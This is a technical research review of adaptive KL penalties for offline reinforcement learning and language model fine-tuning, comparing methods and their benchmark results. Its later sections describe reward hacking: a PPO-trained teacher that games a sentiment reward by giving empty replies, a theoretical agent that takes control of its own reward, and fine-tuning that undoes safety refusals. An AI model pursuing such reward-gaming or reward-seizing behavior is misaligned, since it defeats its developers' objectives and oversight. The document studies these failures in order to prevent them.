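Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, do vary β itself. A small neural network takes the state and outputs β(s). For a policy that outputs a single action π(s), such as a set of motor forces, the network trains to minimize the average over recorded actions a of

(n²·δ² − (a − π(s))²) · β(s)

Here δ is a fixed noise level, usually 0.1, and n sets how many multiples of δ the policy may differ from a recorded action. With n = 2 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.2. A difference of 0.3 makes the bracket negative and training raises β(s), while a difference of 0.1 makes it positive and β(s) falls. For policies that output a probability distribution, the same rule compares the log-probability of the recorded action with that of an action n standard deviations from the mean.

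This is close to having a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, which is what a separate limit for each prompt would require (see the background section). Storing one multiplier per state would be impossible with continuous states, but a network can generalize from similar states. The value of n starts low and rises during training, so the limits loosen as the policy settles near the data. Updates to β(s) stop once the recorded actions are inside the region on average.

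The method also selects which actions to stay close to, since a policy that imitates bad actions can't perform very well. Depending on the dataset, it keeps only trajectories with high returns or only actions that appear better than average for their state. Luo and colleagues added the full method to CQL and to TD3+BC, which penalizes the squared distance from recorded actions. The table shows total D4RL scores, averaged over four runs.

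| Method | Tasks | Original | With selection and β(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 12 walking and running datasets | 1,030 | 1,139 |
| CQL | 6 maze datasets | 294 | 407 |
| TD3+BC | 12 walking and running datasets | 1,001 | 1,117 |
| TD3+BC | 6 maze datasets | 132 | 276 |

These are large gains on the benchmark where ReDS changed little. Much of the difference may come from selecting good actions, as the gains were largest on datasets of mediocre quality and close to zero on several expert ones. In the mazes, the modified version of CQL also included an extra imitation term. But in a separate comparison on some datasets, a varying β(s) beat a fixed coefficient, so selection probably doesn't explain everything. β(s) also changes during training, so a fair test of variation between states would compare it with a single β that follows the same schedule.

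Luo and colleagues want to trust the learned values where data are dense and tighten the constraint where they are sparse, but their rule doesn't measure density. If the policy has learned to reproduce the only recorded action in a state, β(s) falls just as it would after a thousand samples. If a state's recorded actions are split evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, no single action is within 0.2 of both, so β(s) rises however many samples there are. ReDS would instead loosen the constraint there. Selecting good actions avoids the conflict only if one of the two options is clearly better.

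### Counts and breadth can disagree

SPIBB uses the number of samples, and ReDS uses the breadth of recorded behavior. The definition of C_diff includes both, since μ(s) measures how much data a state has. But neither ReDS nor the measure of unevenness in its experiments uses μ(s), because the density of states is hard to estimate.

| | Varied behavior | Nearly uniform behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Many samples | Both allow large changes | Counts allow changes, breadth doesn't |
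| Few samples | Breadth allows changes, counts don't | Neither allows changes |

Suppose the data contain 10,000 visits to a state, and the agent took an unusual action in 300 of them (3%). With a threshold of 20 samples, SPIBB would let the policy switch to that action entirely. Under CQL, the same switch multiplies the action's probability by 33 and incurs a heavy penalty, which ReDS would reduce only by about half. In another state with eight visits, the agent took each of four actions twice. SPIBB would copy the baseline there, while ReDS would treat all four actions as acceptable.

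Counting how often each action was taken would also have worked in Singh and colleagues' maze, given enough data. With 1,000 visits to each square, a move that makes up 5% of the records at a square in a room has 50 samples, while a move into a hallway wall has none. Breadth is useful because the data then include the outcomes of several different actions, and counting each action separately captures this.

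In offline reinforcement learning, every recorded action comes with its outcome, so varied behavior also provides evidence about alternatives. The distinction matters even more for language models, because the breadth of a reference policy shows only that it might answer in many ways. Asked for a poem in Hungarian, it might write a hundred different opening lines even though labelers have never compared two Hungarian poems. Some entropy-weighted token penalties loosen where the reference policy is uncertain, so they would loosen on this prompt, whereas an evidence-weighted penalty would tighten.

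### What carries over to language models

Language generation has one big advantage over these environments. After the policy writes a token, the next context is simply the old context plus that token, so there are no transition probabilities to learn. Only the reward is uncertain. In the small problem, a standard bound on the error of an average (Hoeffding's) gives the same safety level with

N = (8·V_max²/ζ²) · log(2·S·A/δ) ≈ 5,900

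samples per pair instead of 46,000. If a whole response counts as one action, the factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which made thresholds explode in longer problems, disappears as well. Agents that use tools lose part of this advantage, because a website's or a program's reply becomes part of the next context and the policy can't predict it exactly.

Exact counts don't work for language models because prompts and responses almost never repeat. SPIBB would mark everything as uncertain and return the reference policy unchanged. A language model needs something like the pseudo-counts used for the helicopter, based on similarity between both prompts and responses. The Bayesian last layer from the previous section is one candidate, but it pools evidence from different prompts, which the results of Engelen and colleagues show is risky. They knew which states shared the same probabilities, whereas closeness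 in an embedding is only evidence of this. If the embedding places tax advice next to recipes because both are step-by-step instructions, thousands of recipe comparisons will make the reward on tax questions look well supported.

RLHF data also measure reward less directly than offline RL datasets, which usually record the reward of each action. RLHF labelers only compare responses, so a pseudo-count should give little weight to comparisons in which one response is clearly better.

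The error budget is easier to adapt to language model fine-tuning than the cutoff. A developer could estimate e(x) for each prompt as the uncertainty in the differences between its responses' rewards, and limit the divergence to ε²/(2·e(x)²). A small network like that of Luo and colleagues could then learn the β(x) that enforces these limits, raising it on prompts where the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it where the policy is below the limit. This would add the soft version of SPIBB's evidence-dependent limit to Luo and colleagues' rule, which doesn't have one.

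## Penalties that vary by token or by training example

Researchers have already tried language model penalties whose strength varies within a training run, but hardly any of these penalties depend on how much data supports the reward. Most vary from token to token:

penalty = β · Σ_t w_t · log(π(y_t|c_t) / π_ref(y_t|c_t))

Here c_t is the context at position t, and w_t is the weight. If every w_t is 1, this is the uniform penalty. If w_t depends only on c_t, it sets a separate anchor strength for each context. *MGE-PO* shows that the optimal policy formula then holds for the next token, with β·w_t in place of β and the value of choosing each token in place of the reward. For example, if two tokens start with a probability of 0.5 each, their values differ by 1 and β = 0.5, the better token gets a probability of 0.84 at w_t = 1.2, 0.88 at w_t = 1 and over 0.999 at w_t = 0.2.

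### Loosening the anchor where a model is uncertain

Sometimes a policy needs to depart from its reference at only a few tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied a case like this. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it longer numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model was tempted to treat the number as shorter than it was. A mistake at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer. The pretrained model was also less certain there than elsewhere, so they used its certainty as the weight:

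w_t = ((H_max − H_t) / H_max)^k

H_t is the entropy of the reference policy's next-token distribution. It is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, H_max, when all tokens are equally likely. The exponent k controls how quickly the weight falls as entropy grows.

They fine-tuned a model pretrained on up to 7 digits to add 8-digit numbers. The weighted penalty clearly beat the standard one over a wide range of k. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its initial value. But the weight never exceeds 1, so the weighted penalty is also weaker overall, and a smaller uniform β might have helped too.

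The formula also depends on vocabulary size. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two tokens, k = 10 gives a weight of 0.11 with a vocabulary of 32 characters but 0.55 with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. A modern language model would need a much larger k for the same effect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to math and programming problems. Their method, Archer, ranks the tokens in each response by entropy. It applies no KL penalty to the top 20%, which tend to be words that steer the reasoning, and a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to the rest, which tend to carry facts or finish words. The ranking is done per response because a threshold for the whole batch could exempt only about 4% of the tokens in a low-entropy response. Archer also gives the exempt tokens looser clipping, PPO's limit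 on how much one update can change a token's probability.

On six math benchmarks, Archer's average accuracy was 4.6 to 5.8 points above GRPO's for models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. This isn't a gain over a uniform penalty, because the GRPO runs had no KL penalty at all and used different clipping. Liu and colleagues report that a uniform penalty slowed learning and lowered final performance, but their main comparisons don't include one. Their tests on a programming benchmark give some idea of what each part contributes:

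| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 26.0% |
| Archer without its KL penalty | 26.6% |
| Archer with the same clipping for all tokens | 27.7% |
| Archer | 29.4% |
| Archer with a KL coefficient of 0.005 | 26.2% |

Both the penalty and the looser clipping seem to help. The penalty's overall strength also matters a lot, since a coefficient five times as large (last row) removed nearly all of the gain even though the penalty applied to the same tokens.

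SENT, from Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, has three levels. High-entropy tokens get a coefficient of 0, and most of the other 80% get 0.5. A tiny group of low-entropy tokens gets 2. These are tokens for which the following product is especially large:

(log-probability − average log-probability) · (advantage − average advantage)

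The advantage is how far a response's reward exceeds the average for its prompt. Training on such tokens makes the policy lose variety fastest, and SENT is meant to prevent this loss. It also presents questions from easy to hard. The table averages the accuracies that Cao and colleagues report on six math benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9% |
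| GRPO | 35.4% |
| GRPO with ordered questions | 42.1% |
| GRPO with a penalty on low-entropy tokens only | 42.3% |
| The same, with the stronger penalty on the tiny group | 43.3% |
| Full SENT | 43.8% |

Ordering the questions alone produced most of the gain, and so did the selective penalty alone. The GRPO baseline ended below its starting point, so almost any stabilizing change might have looked good. The baseline also used a uniform penalty coefficient of 0.001, whereas SENT's coefficients average about 0.4 over all tokens, roughly 400 times as much. The improvement could therefore come from the stronger penalty rather than from where SENT applies it.

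The fairest test of an entropy weight is in *MGE-PO*, which uses

w_t = 1 + 0.2 · (1 − H_t/H̄)

where H̄ is the average entropy in the batch, and negative weights become zero. A token with zero entropy gets a weight of 1.2, and one with six times the average entropy gets 0. The method also has a new rule for crediting responses and a new way of selecting questions. The table shows average accuracy on four math benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model, with β = 0.001 throughout.

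| Other components in use | Uniform penalty | Entropy-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rule | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Question selection | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Both | 43.9% | 45.4% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of 0.9 to 1.5 points could be partly luck. The penalty's total strength may also have changed, even though the weights average 1 before the cutoff at zero. Suppose 80% of tokens have zero entropy and get a weight of 1.2, while the other 20% have five times the average entropy and get a weight of 0.2. If 90% of the divergence occurs at the high-entropy tokens, which is plausible after this kind of training, the weighted penalty is 30% of the uniform one.

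Vassoyan and colleagues measure the entropy of the frozen reference policy, while Archer, SENT and *MGE-PO* measure the entropy of the policy being trained. Suppose the reference policy is split 50/50 between two ways to continue a proof, and training moves the policy to 99/1. Vassoyan and colleagues' method still applies almost no penalty to that choice. Under the other three, the trained policy's entropy is now low, so the penalty there rises and pulls the policy back toward 50/50. This helps preserve variety, which is SENT's goal, but it could also undo a useful correction.

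### Holding important or early tokens closer

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, give more weight to the tokens that matter most for quality. Their method, AttentionPO, first asks the reference model which of two responses is better. It then measures how much attention the model pays to each token of the responses when it produces its one-token verdict. After averaging over both orders of the two responses, it scales the weights to average 1 within each response and puts them into the DPO loss:

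implied reward = β · Σ_t w_t · log(π(y_t|c_t) / π_ref(y_t|c_t))

In a typical response, the largest weight is about 33 times the average. Tokens with the highest weights include "Yes", "True" and "doesn".

Huang and colleagues argue that important tokens need a tighter constraint because they dominate the reward and are therefore the most likely targets for overoptimization. That reasoning works if the reward is fixed. In DPO, however, the same weights also define the implied reward, and the paper's gradient analysis shows that the policy learns more on high-weight tokens. A token with a tighter constraint may therefore move further from the reference policy. For example, if training can adjust two tokens separately, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, gradient descent raises the weighted sum of their log-ratios by 1 by moving the log-ratios by 0.6 and 0.2. With equal weights of 1, it would move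 both by 0.5.

The results against ordinary DPO are mixed. The table covers two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the others are win rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned base model, DPO | Fine-tuned base model, AttentionPO | Instruct model, DPO | Instruct model, AttentionPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 22.9 | 21.6 | 49.0 | 60.8 |
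| AlpacaEval, unadjusted | 17.7 | 20.2 | 44.7 | 58.3 |
| MT-Bench | 6.54 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 7.19 |
| Arena-Hard | 38.5 | 49.7 | 54.0 | 52.1 |

Position in the response can also set the strength. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes a model's first few output tokens, such as the opening words of a refusal. Later fine-tuning can easily undo these changes. To protect them, they replaced the usual supervised loss with

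loss = −Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log(π(y_t|c_t) / π_ref(y_t|c_t)))

where σ is the logistic function and the reference policy is the safety-trained model. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by 2σ(−β_t · log-ratio), which starts at 1. Once a token has become ten times as likely as under the reference policy, this factor is 0.02 at β_t = 2 but still 0.89 at β_t = 0.1. Training therefore almost stops pushing on the early tokens while it continues on the rest.

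When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B-Chat on harmful examples, it complied with about 89% of harmful test requests after ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% after fine-tuning with the constraint. Ordinary fine-tuning has no anchor, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of varying β_t. Qi and colleagues chose the tokens to protect by studying which ones the reference model's safety depends on. That is a better reason for a tight anchor than the reference model's certainty alone.

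### A different β for each training pair

In DPO, β anchors the policy and also affects how hard training pushes on each pair. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is −log σ(β·Δ), so training pushes Δ up with strength β·σ(−β·Δ). Raising β increases this strength when β·Δ is below about 1.28 and reduces it above that. A larger β therefore makes training push harder on the pair at first and ease off sooner.

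β-DPO, introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2024, raises β when the implied reward margins β·Δ are larger than usual. The idea is that a very large margin may mean that the pair has little left to teach. Its authors argued that β should depend on the quality of each pair, but the method uses one value for a whole batch:

β = β₀ · (1 + α · (average margin in the batch − running average margin))

With α = 0.6, a batch whose average margin is 0.5 above the running average gets a β 30% above β₀.

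Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set β separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, asks whether a slightly different β would separate the two responses better. Training a new model for each β would be far too expensive, so it estimates the result by combining the two models' logits (the raw token scores before they become probabilities):

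logits at β/λ ≈ λ · policy logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits

It tries λ = 1 + ε and λ = 1 − ε. If the log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected response grows steadily as β falls, the pair's β becomes β/(1 + ε). If the gap grows steadily as β rises, it becomes β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average of these β values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

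For small ε, differentiating with respect to λ shows what this rule measures. The log-probability of a response changes at a rate equal to its log-ratio minus K, the sum of the next-token KL divergences along the response. So ε-DPO lowers β when

Δ > K(preferred) − K(rejected)

and raises it when the inequality is reversed. If the two sums are similar, β falls on pairs where the policy has moved toward the preferred response and rises where it has moved toward the rejected one. This fits what Lee and colleagues observed, that pairs with a raised β had smaller margins on average, which is the opposite of β-DPO's rule. They regard it as a stronger training signal for confusing examples. But a pair may be confusing because its label is wrong, and then ε-DPO pushes harder toward the wrong answer.

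The table shows win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. TR-DPO keeps β fixed and updates the reference policy during training, either by replacing it with the current policy or by blending the two. The β-DPO and TR-DPO figures come from those methods' own papers.

| Method | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
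| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | not reported |
| TR-DPO, replacing the reference | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, blending | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

These gains over DPO are substantial, but ε-DPO can also change the average β. If ε = 0.01 and the method lowers β for 60% of pairs and raises it for 40%, the average β falls by about 0.2% per step, reaching 39% of its starting value after 500 steps. Lee and colleagues found that a larger ε made both the win rate and the divergence rise faster, so some of the benefit may come from a weaker anchor overall.

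### Weakening the anchor on high-scoring responses

ADRPO, from *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), uses the advantage of each response. In its basic form the coefficient is

β = β₀ − A

where A is the advantage, clipped to a set range. With β₀ = 0.5 and a range of −0.4 to 0.4, the best responses get a coefficient of 0.1 and the worst get 0.9. The policy can then move quickly toward good responses while the anchor limits the damage from bad ones. Fan and colleagues developed the method mainly for image generation, where they report better results than with fixed regularization, and also applied it to language models and to reasoning about audio.

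This is sensible if the reward is correct, but if it is wrong, a high advantage is partly a sign of a large error. When true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of the advantage that comes from error is the error variance divided by the total variance. That share is about 4% and 80% for the two prompts in the section on guarantees, whose errors had standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation on each prompt, a response one standard deviation above the average gets A = 1 on both. ADRPO would therefore weaken the anchor equally on both, even though most of the second response's advantage is expected to come from error. An evidence-weighted penalty would hold the policy closer to the reference on the second prompt.

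The rule applies the weakest penalty to the responses that a flawed reward model overrates most. In the example from Pan and colleagues' work on reward uncertainty, a verbose answer with a spurious score had the highest advantage in its group, so ADRPO would give it the weakest anchor. If the clipping range extends beyond β₀, the coefficient can become negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus for leaving the reference policy.

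### What the weight multiplies

A weight can only work as intended if the penalty it multiplies pulls the policy in the right direction, and as the background section noted, some estimates of the KL divergence don't. Write ℓ for the log-ratio of a sampled token, log π − log π_ref. A 2020 note by John Schulman popularized three estimators:

| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient when placed in the loss |
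|---|---|---|
| ℓ | The KL divergence | Zero |
| ℓ²/2 | Close to the KL divergence for small changes | The correct gradient |
| e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | The KL divergence | The gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

Differentiating each estimator with the sampled tokens held fixed gives ∇log π multiplied by 1, ℓ, and 1 − e^(−ℓ), respectively. ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities sum to 1. The correct gradient of the divergence is the average of ℓ·∇log π, which only the second estimator reproduces.

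GRPO uses the third estimator. Its factor, 1 − e^(−ℓ), is 0.5 for a token whose probability has doubled and 0.99 for one that has become 100 times as likely. The correct factors for the same two tokens are 0.69 and 4.6. Because GRPO's factor never exceeds 1, the pull barely strengthens as the policy moves further toward an unusual token.

This matters most for responses that are rare under the reference policy, which the reward model's data are also least likely to cover. Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it 1 point above the alternative. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy under the ordinary KL penalty gives the response with probability 0.0007. Under the reversed divergence, that probability is about 0.5, falling to 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.0002 at β = 2.5. So with GRPO's estimator, a developer who uses β(x) to restrain the policy from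 such responses has to keep β(x) well above the largest reward gap that might be an error. A β(x) from the shrinkage formula, which assumes the ordinary divergence, could be far too low.

Weights that depend on the sampled token or response can cause another problem. If ADRPO's coefficient multiplied the first estimator in the loss, the gradient would be the average of (β₀ − A)·∇log π. The β₀ part averages to zero, leaving −A·∇log π, which is the ordinary gradient for increasing the reward. The penalty would then push the policy harder toward high-scoring responses without anchoring it to the reference. A weight that depends only on the context can't have this effect.

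Vassoyan and colleagues use the second estimator, which works well with a context-dependent weight. *MGE-PO* uses the third and evaluates it on responses sampled before the update, so its averages become approximate once the policy changes.

### Comparing penalties at equal divergence

A weight can change both where the policy moves and how far it moves in total, and the second effect alone can raise scores. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 1/3, the gain in gold reward is 1.90 at a divergence of 9 nats and 2.15 at 16. A weighting scheme that let the divergence rise from 9 to 16 nats would therefore show a 13% larger gain even if the weights were random.

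A fair comparison therefore requires equal total KL divergence. Developers can train with several values of β under each penalty, measure the ordinary unweighted divergence on fresh responses to the same held-out prompts, and compare quality where the divergences match. Using the same β or making the weights average 1 isn't enough. For example, ADRPO's average coefficient can stay at β₀, but its total penalty, which is β₀ times the divergence minus the average of A·ℓ, falls as the policy learns to favor high-advantage responses.

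| Method | What sets the strength | Main comparison | Equal KL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassoyan and colleagues | Reference policy's certainty | Standard KL penalty | Not shown; the weight can only weaken the penalty |
| Archer | Current policy's entropy | No KL penalty | No |
| SENT | Current policy's entropy, and covariance | Uniform penalty with a far smaller coefficient | No |
| *MGE-PO* | Current policy's entropy | Uniform penalty with the same β | Not shown |
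| AttentionPO | Reference policy's attention | DPO | Not shown; only the average weight is equal |
| ε-DPO | Whether the policy agrees with the label | DPO and TR-DPO | Partly |

ε-DPO comes closest. Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on human preferences with four values of β and plotted win rate against divergence. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO, and TR-DPO couldn't match it at the same divergence. But their claim about equal divergence concerns TR-DPO, not DPO with a fixed β, and another model judged the responses. The GPT-2 experiment with variance-weighted KL, described in the section on deriving β(x), did end at similar divergences for both penalties, though its benefit varied between repetitions.

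Passing this test would show that a weighting scheme puts the divergence in better places. To learn why those places are better, developers also need the control with shuffled weights proposed in the same section.

### Certainty and agreement are not evidence

None of the signals in the table measures how much data supports the reward. An entropy weight may happen to be right, as when a policy splits its probability between two proofs that a program can check perfectly. But it also loosens the anchor on the Hungarian poem from the previous section, where little data supports the reward, and tightens it at a proof step where the policy's entropy is low, even though the reward there is reliable.

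These experiments couldn't have revealed the difference. Vassoyan and colleagues, Archer, SENT and *MGE-PO* all used rewards from checking answers, which are equally reliable on every problem. The DPO variants trained on preference pairs without varying how many judgments supported each pair.

Vassoyan and colleagues recognize that certainty can be misleading, and note that an ideal weight would also account for uncertainty about the pretrained model itself. It would do this by averaging the predictions of all the models that the pretraining data could plausibly have produced. If half of those models put nearly all their probability on one token and half on another, each would have low entropy, but their average would be split about evenly between the two tokens. Such a weight would still measure the evidence behind the reference policy, not the evidence behind the reward. They left this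 uncertainty out because they took the pretrained model as given.

An evidence-based weight would be harder to build for single tokens than for prompts. Labelers compare whole responses, so their comparisons don't directly measure how much better one next token is than another. A developer would have to estimate how choosing each token affects the expected reward of the finished response, and how uncertain that estimate is. A weight on the whole prompt requires only the uncertainty in the reward differences between complete responses.

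## When the reference model is itself unreliable

Raising β(x) on a prompt pulls the policy toward the reference policy's answers to that prompt, which helps only if those answers are good. In offline reinforcement learning, SPIBB falls back on a baseline that people already use. A language model's reference policy instead imitates the people who wrote its training text, and it may do so badly on the same prompts where reward data are scarce.

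### What an imitator can't rule out

The trusted policy, τ, is the behavior of the people whom the reference policy, π_ref, is trained to imitate. This training makes KL(τ ‖ π_ref) small, so π_ref gives reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it puts little limit on the probability of things they never do. The fine-tuning penalty then keeps KL(π ‖ π_ref) small, but KL(π ‖ τ) can still be infinite, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. For example, suppose people never insult a customer, and the reference policy does so 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. KL(τ ‖ π_ref) is then only 0.01 nats, and a fine-tuned policy that copies π_ref exactly incurs no penalty for insulting one customer in a hundred.

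A careful imitator has good reason to leave some probability on such actions. Consider a simple Bayesian imitator that starts out regarding every mix of A possible actions as equally plausible. If it has seen N choices in some state and none of them was a particular action, it gives that action a probability of 1/(N + A). A policy that always takes the action therefore has a divergence of log(N + A):

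| Demonstrations in this state (N), with A = 10 | Probability of an action never seen | Divergence if the policy always takes it (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 990 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 99,990 | 0.00001 | 11.5 |

The penalty gives the least protection where demonstrations are scarcest.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a more reassuring bound for an imitator that mixes observed frequencies with a fixed fallback distribution. The imitator's divergence from the expert in a state shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. But the proof assumes that the fallback distribution's divergence from the expert's policy is limited. This excludes the worrying case, in which the fallback gives some probability to an action the expert would never take.

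### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator, ξ, based on Solomonoff induction. It gives every program that could describe people's behavior a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), then updates these weights using data on what people do. Simple patterns therefore start with far more weight than complicated ones.

Now take an event E that has never happened before. For every program that describes people's behavior, there is another that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to maximizing some utility U, such as total reward. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other. The switching program is longer by at most

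Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d bits

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, h is the history so far, and v is the switching program's target value. The program searches for a policy that reaches v, and needs the number v·ξ(h) to determine when to stop. The constant d covers the code for the search and the switch.

Together, the switching programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight when E happens. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the utility-maximizing policy. This leads to the theorem: for any v below the best achievable value, there is a policy π whose value exceeds v and for which

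KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ · log 2

in nats. (The paper divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser bound that is also true.)

The divergence here covers all the policy's future actions. If Δ were 30 bits, the policy could switch to near-optimal reward-seeking with a total divergence of about 21 nats, or 0.002 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.05, the penalty for the whole switch would be about 1 unit of reward. The bound doesn't depend on the trusted policy, so the penalty stays small even if people would never act this way. The policy can also imitate people without penalty until E occurs.

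An unreliable reference model wouldn't matter if the reward were right. Cohen and colleagues assume that it isn't, and that nearly maximal reward is a bad sign. Their main example is an agent that takes control of its own reward and sets it to the maximum forever.

Replacing KL with total variation distance would be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, so a budget of 0.1 lets a policy give 10% probability to an action that the reference policy never takes, whereas any finite KL budget keeps that action at zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the flawed utility gain probability, even if the reference policy is perfect.

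### Why more data helps slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound either. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so an event E that is still new has to be more complicated, which raises K(E). Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in an adult's past month with the simplest new event in a baby's second month of life. The adult's event takes longer to describe, but perhaps not much longer.

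The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even log log t, where t is the time so far. The proof treats the arrival of each time step as an event. Time step 10^100, for example, is unprecedented when it arrives and has a very short description. However long an agent has been running, some time step with a short description still lies ahead.

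This proof doesn't establish how long the agent would have to wait. The next very simple date might fall long after the agent's lifetime, so the proof alone doesn't show that simple new events are common in practice. As evidence that they are, Cohen and colleagues cite experience with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

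Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens with a real language model, using Mixtral 8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. It generated the student's side of a conversation and served as the reference policy for a teacher trained with PPO. After each student reply, a classifier rated the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

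They had trouble with an ordinary fixed penalty. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. So they built a policy network that couldn't exceed a set divergence budget per episode, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran four experiments with the 10-nat budget and three with the 20-nat budget, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments, in which the agent had learned little.

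With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the conversation became a series of empty turns worth 0.5 each. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it gave empty replies less reliably. In both cases, it used much of its budget in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the reference model predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 20 nats would reduce the reward by 1, which two empty replies would offset.

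GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts from the different policies. The table shows how often it chose the first-named one.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model vs. 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Reference model vs. 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat policy vs. 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the episodes without raising the divergence budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. The average divergence per token had halved, but the policy looked no closer to the reference. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence of a conversation instead of the average per token.

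They also argue that the reference model must be wrong about how people behave. A policy that always does what the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 nats, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. This is plausible, but they didn't check the training data. Text from the web contains blank templates and broken transcripts, so Mixtral may have learned about empty turns from real examples. The experiment shows that a policy can reach simple, bad behavior with a small divergence when the reward favors it. It doesn't show that the gap widens where demonstrations are scarce, because it didn't compare familiar conversations with unfamiliar ones.

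Nearly all of the divergence from the reference policy occurs when the policy switches to odd behavior, so an evidence-weighted penalty needs a high β(x) at that point. If the switch happens in a familiar context, where β(x) is low, raising β(x) later in the conversation won't undo it, because by then the reference policy also assigns high probability to the odd behavior.

### A reference that asks for help

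Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, instead of averaging over all its models. A model counts as plausible if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models that are at least as likely. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

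Here is an example with two equally likely models:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Refer the user to an expert | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Do something odd | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.2 |

A policy that always does the odd thing is 3 nats from the average but infinitely far from the pessimistic imitator.

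The guarantee holds because the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the true demonstrator would, as long as the demonstrator is on the list. A lower probability in the reference means a larger divergence, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. The demonstrator stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the demonstrator's prior weight. For example, if the prior weight is 0.001 and the allowed failure probability δ is 0.01, α must be below 0.00001.

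The method requires that the policy be able to ask for help. If the policy always had to act, lowering every action's probability by the same factor would change nothing for a single choice, because the factor would cancel when the probabilities are normalized by Z(x). The policy has to be allowed to leave some probability unused, and someone has to be available to answer when it asks.

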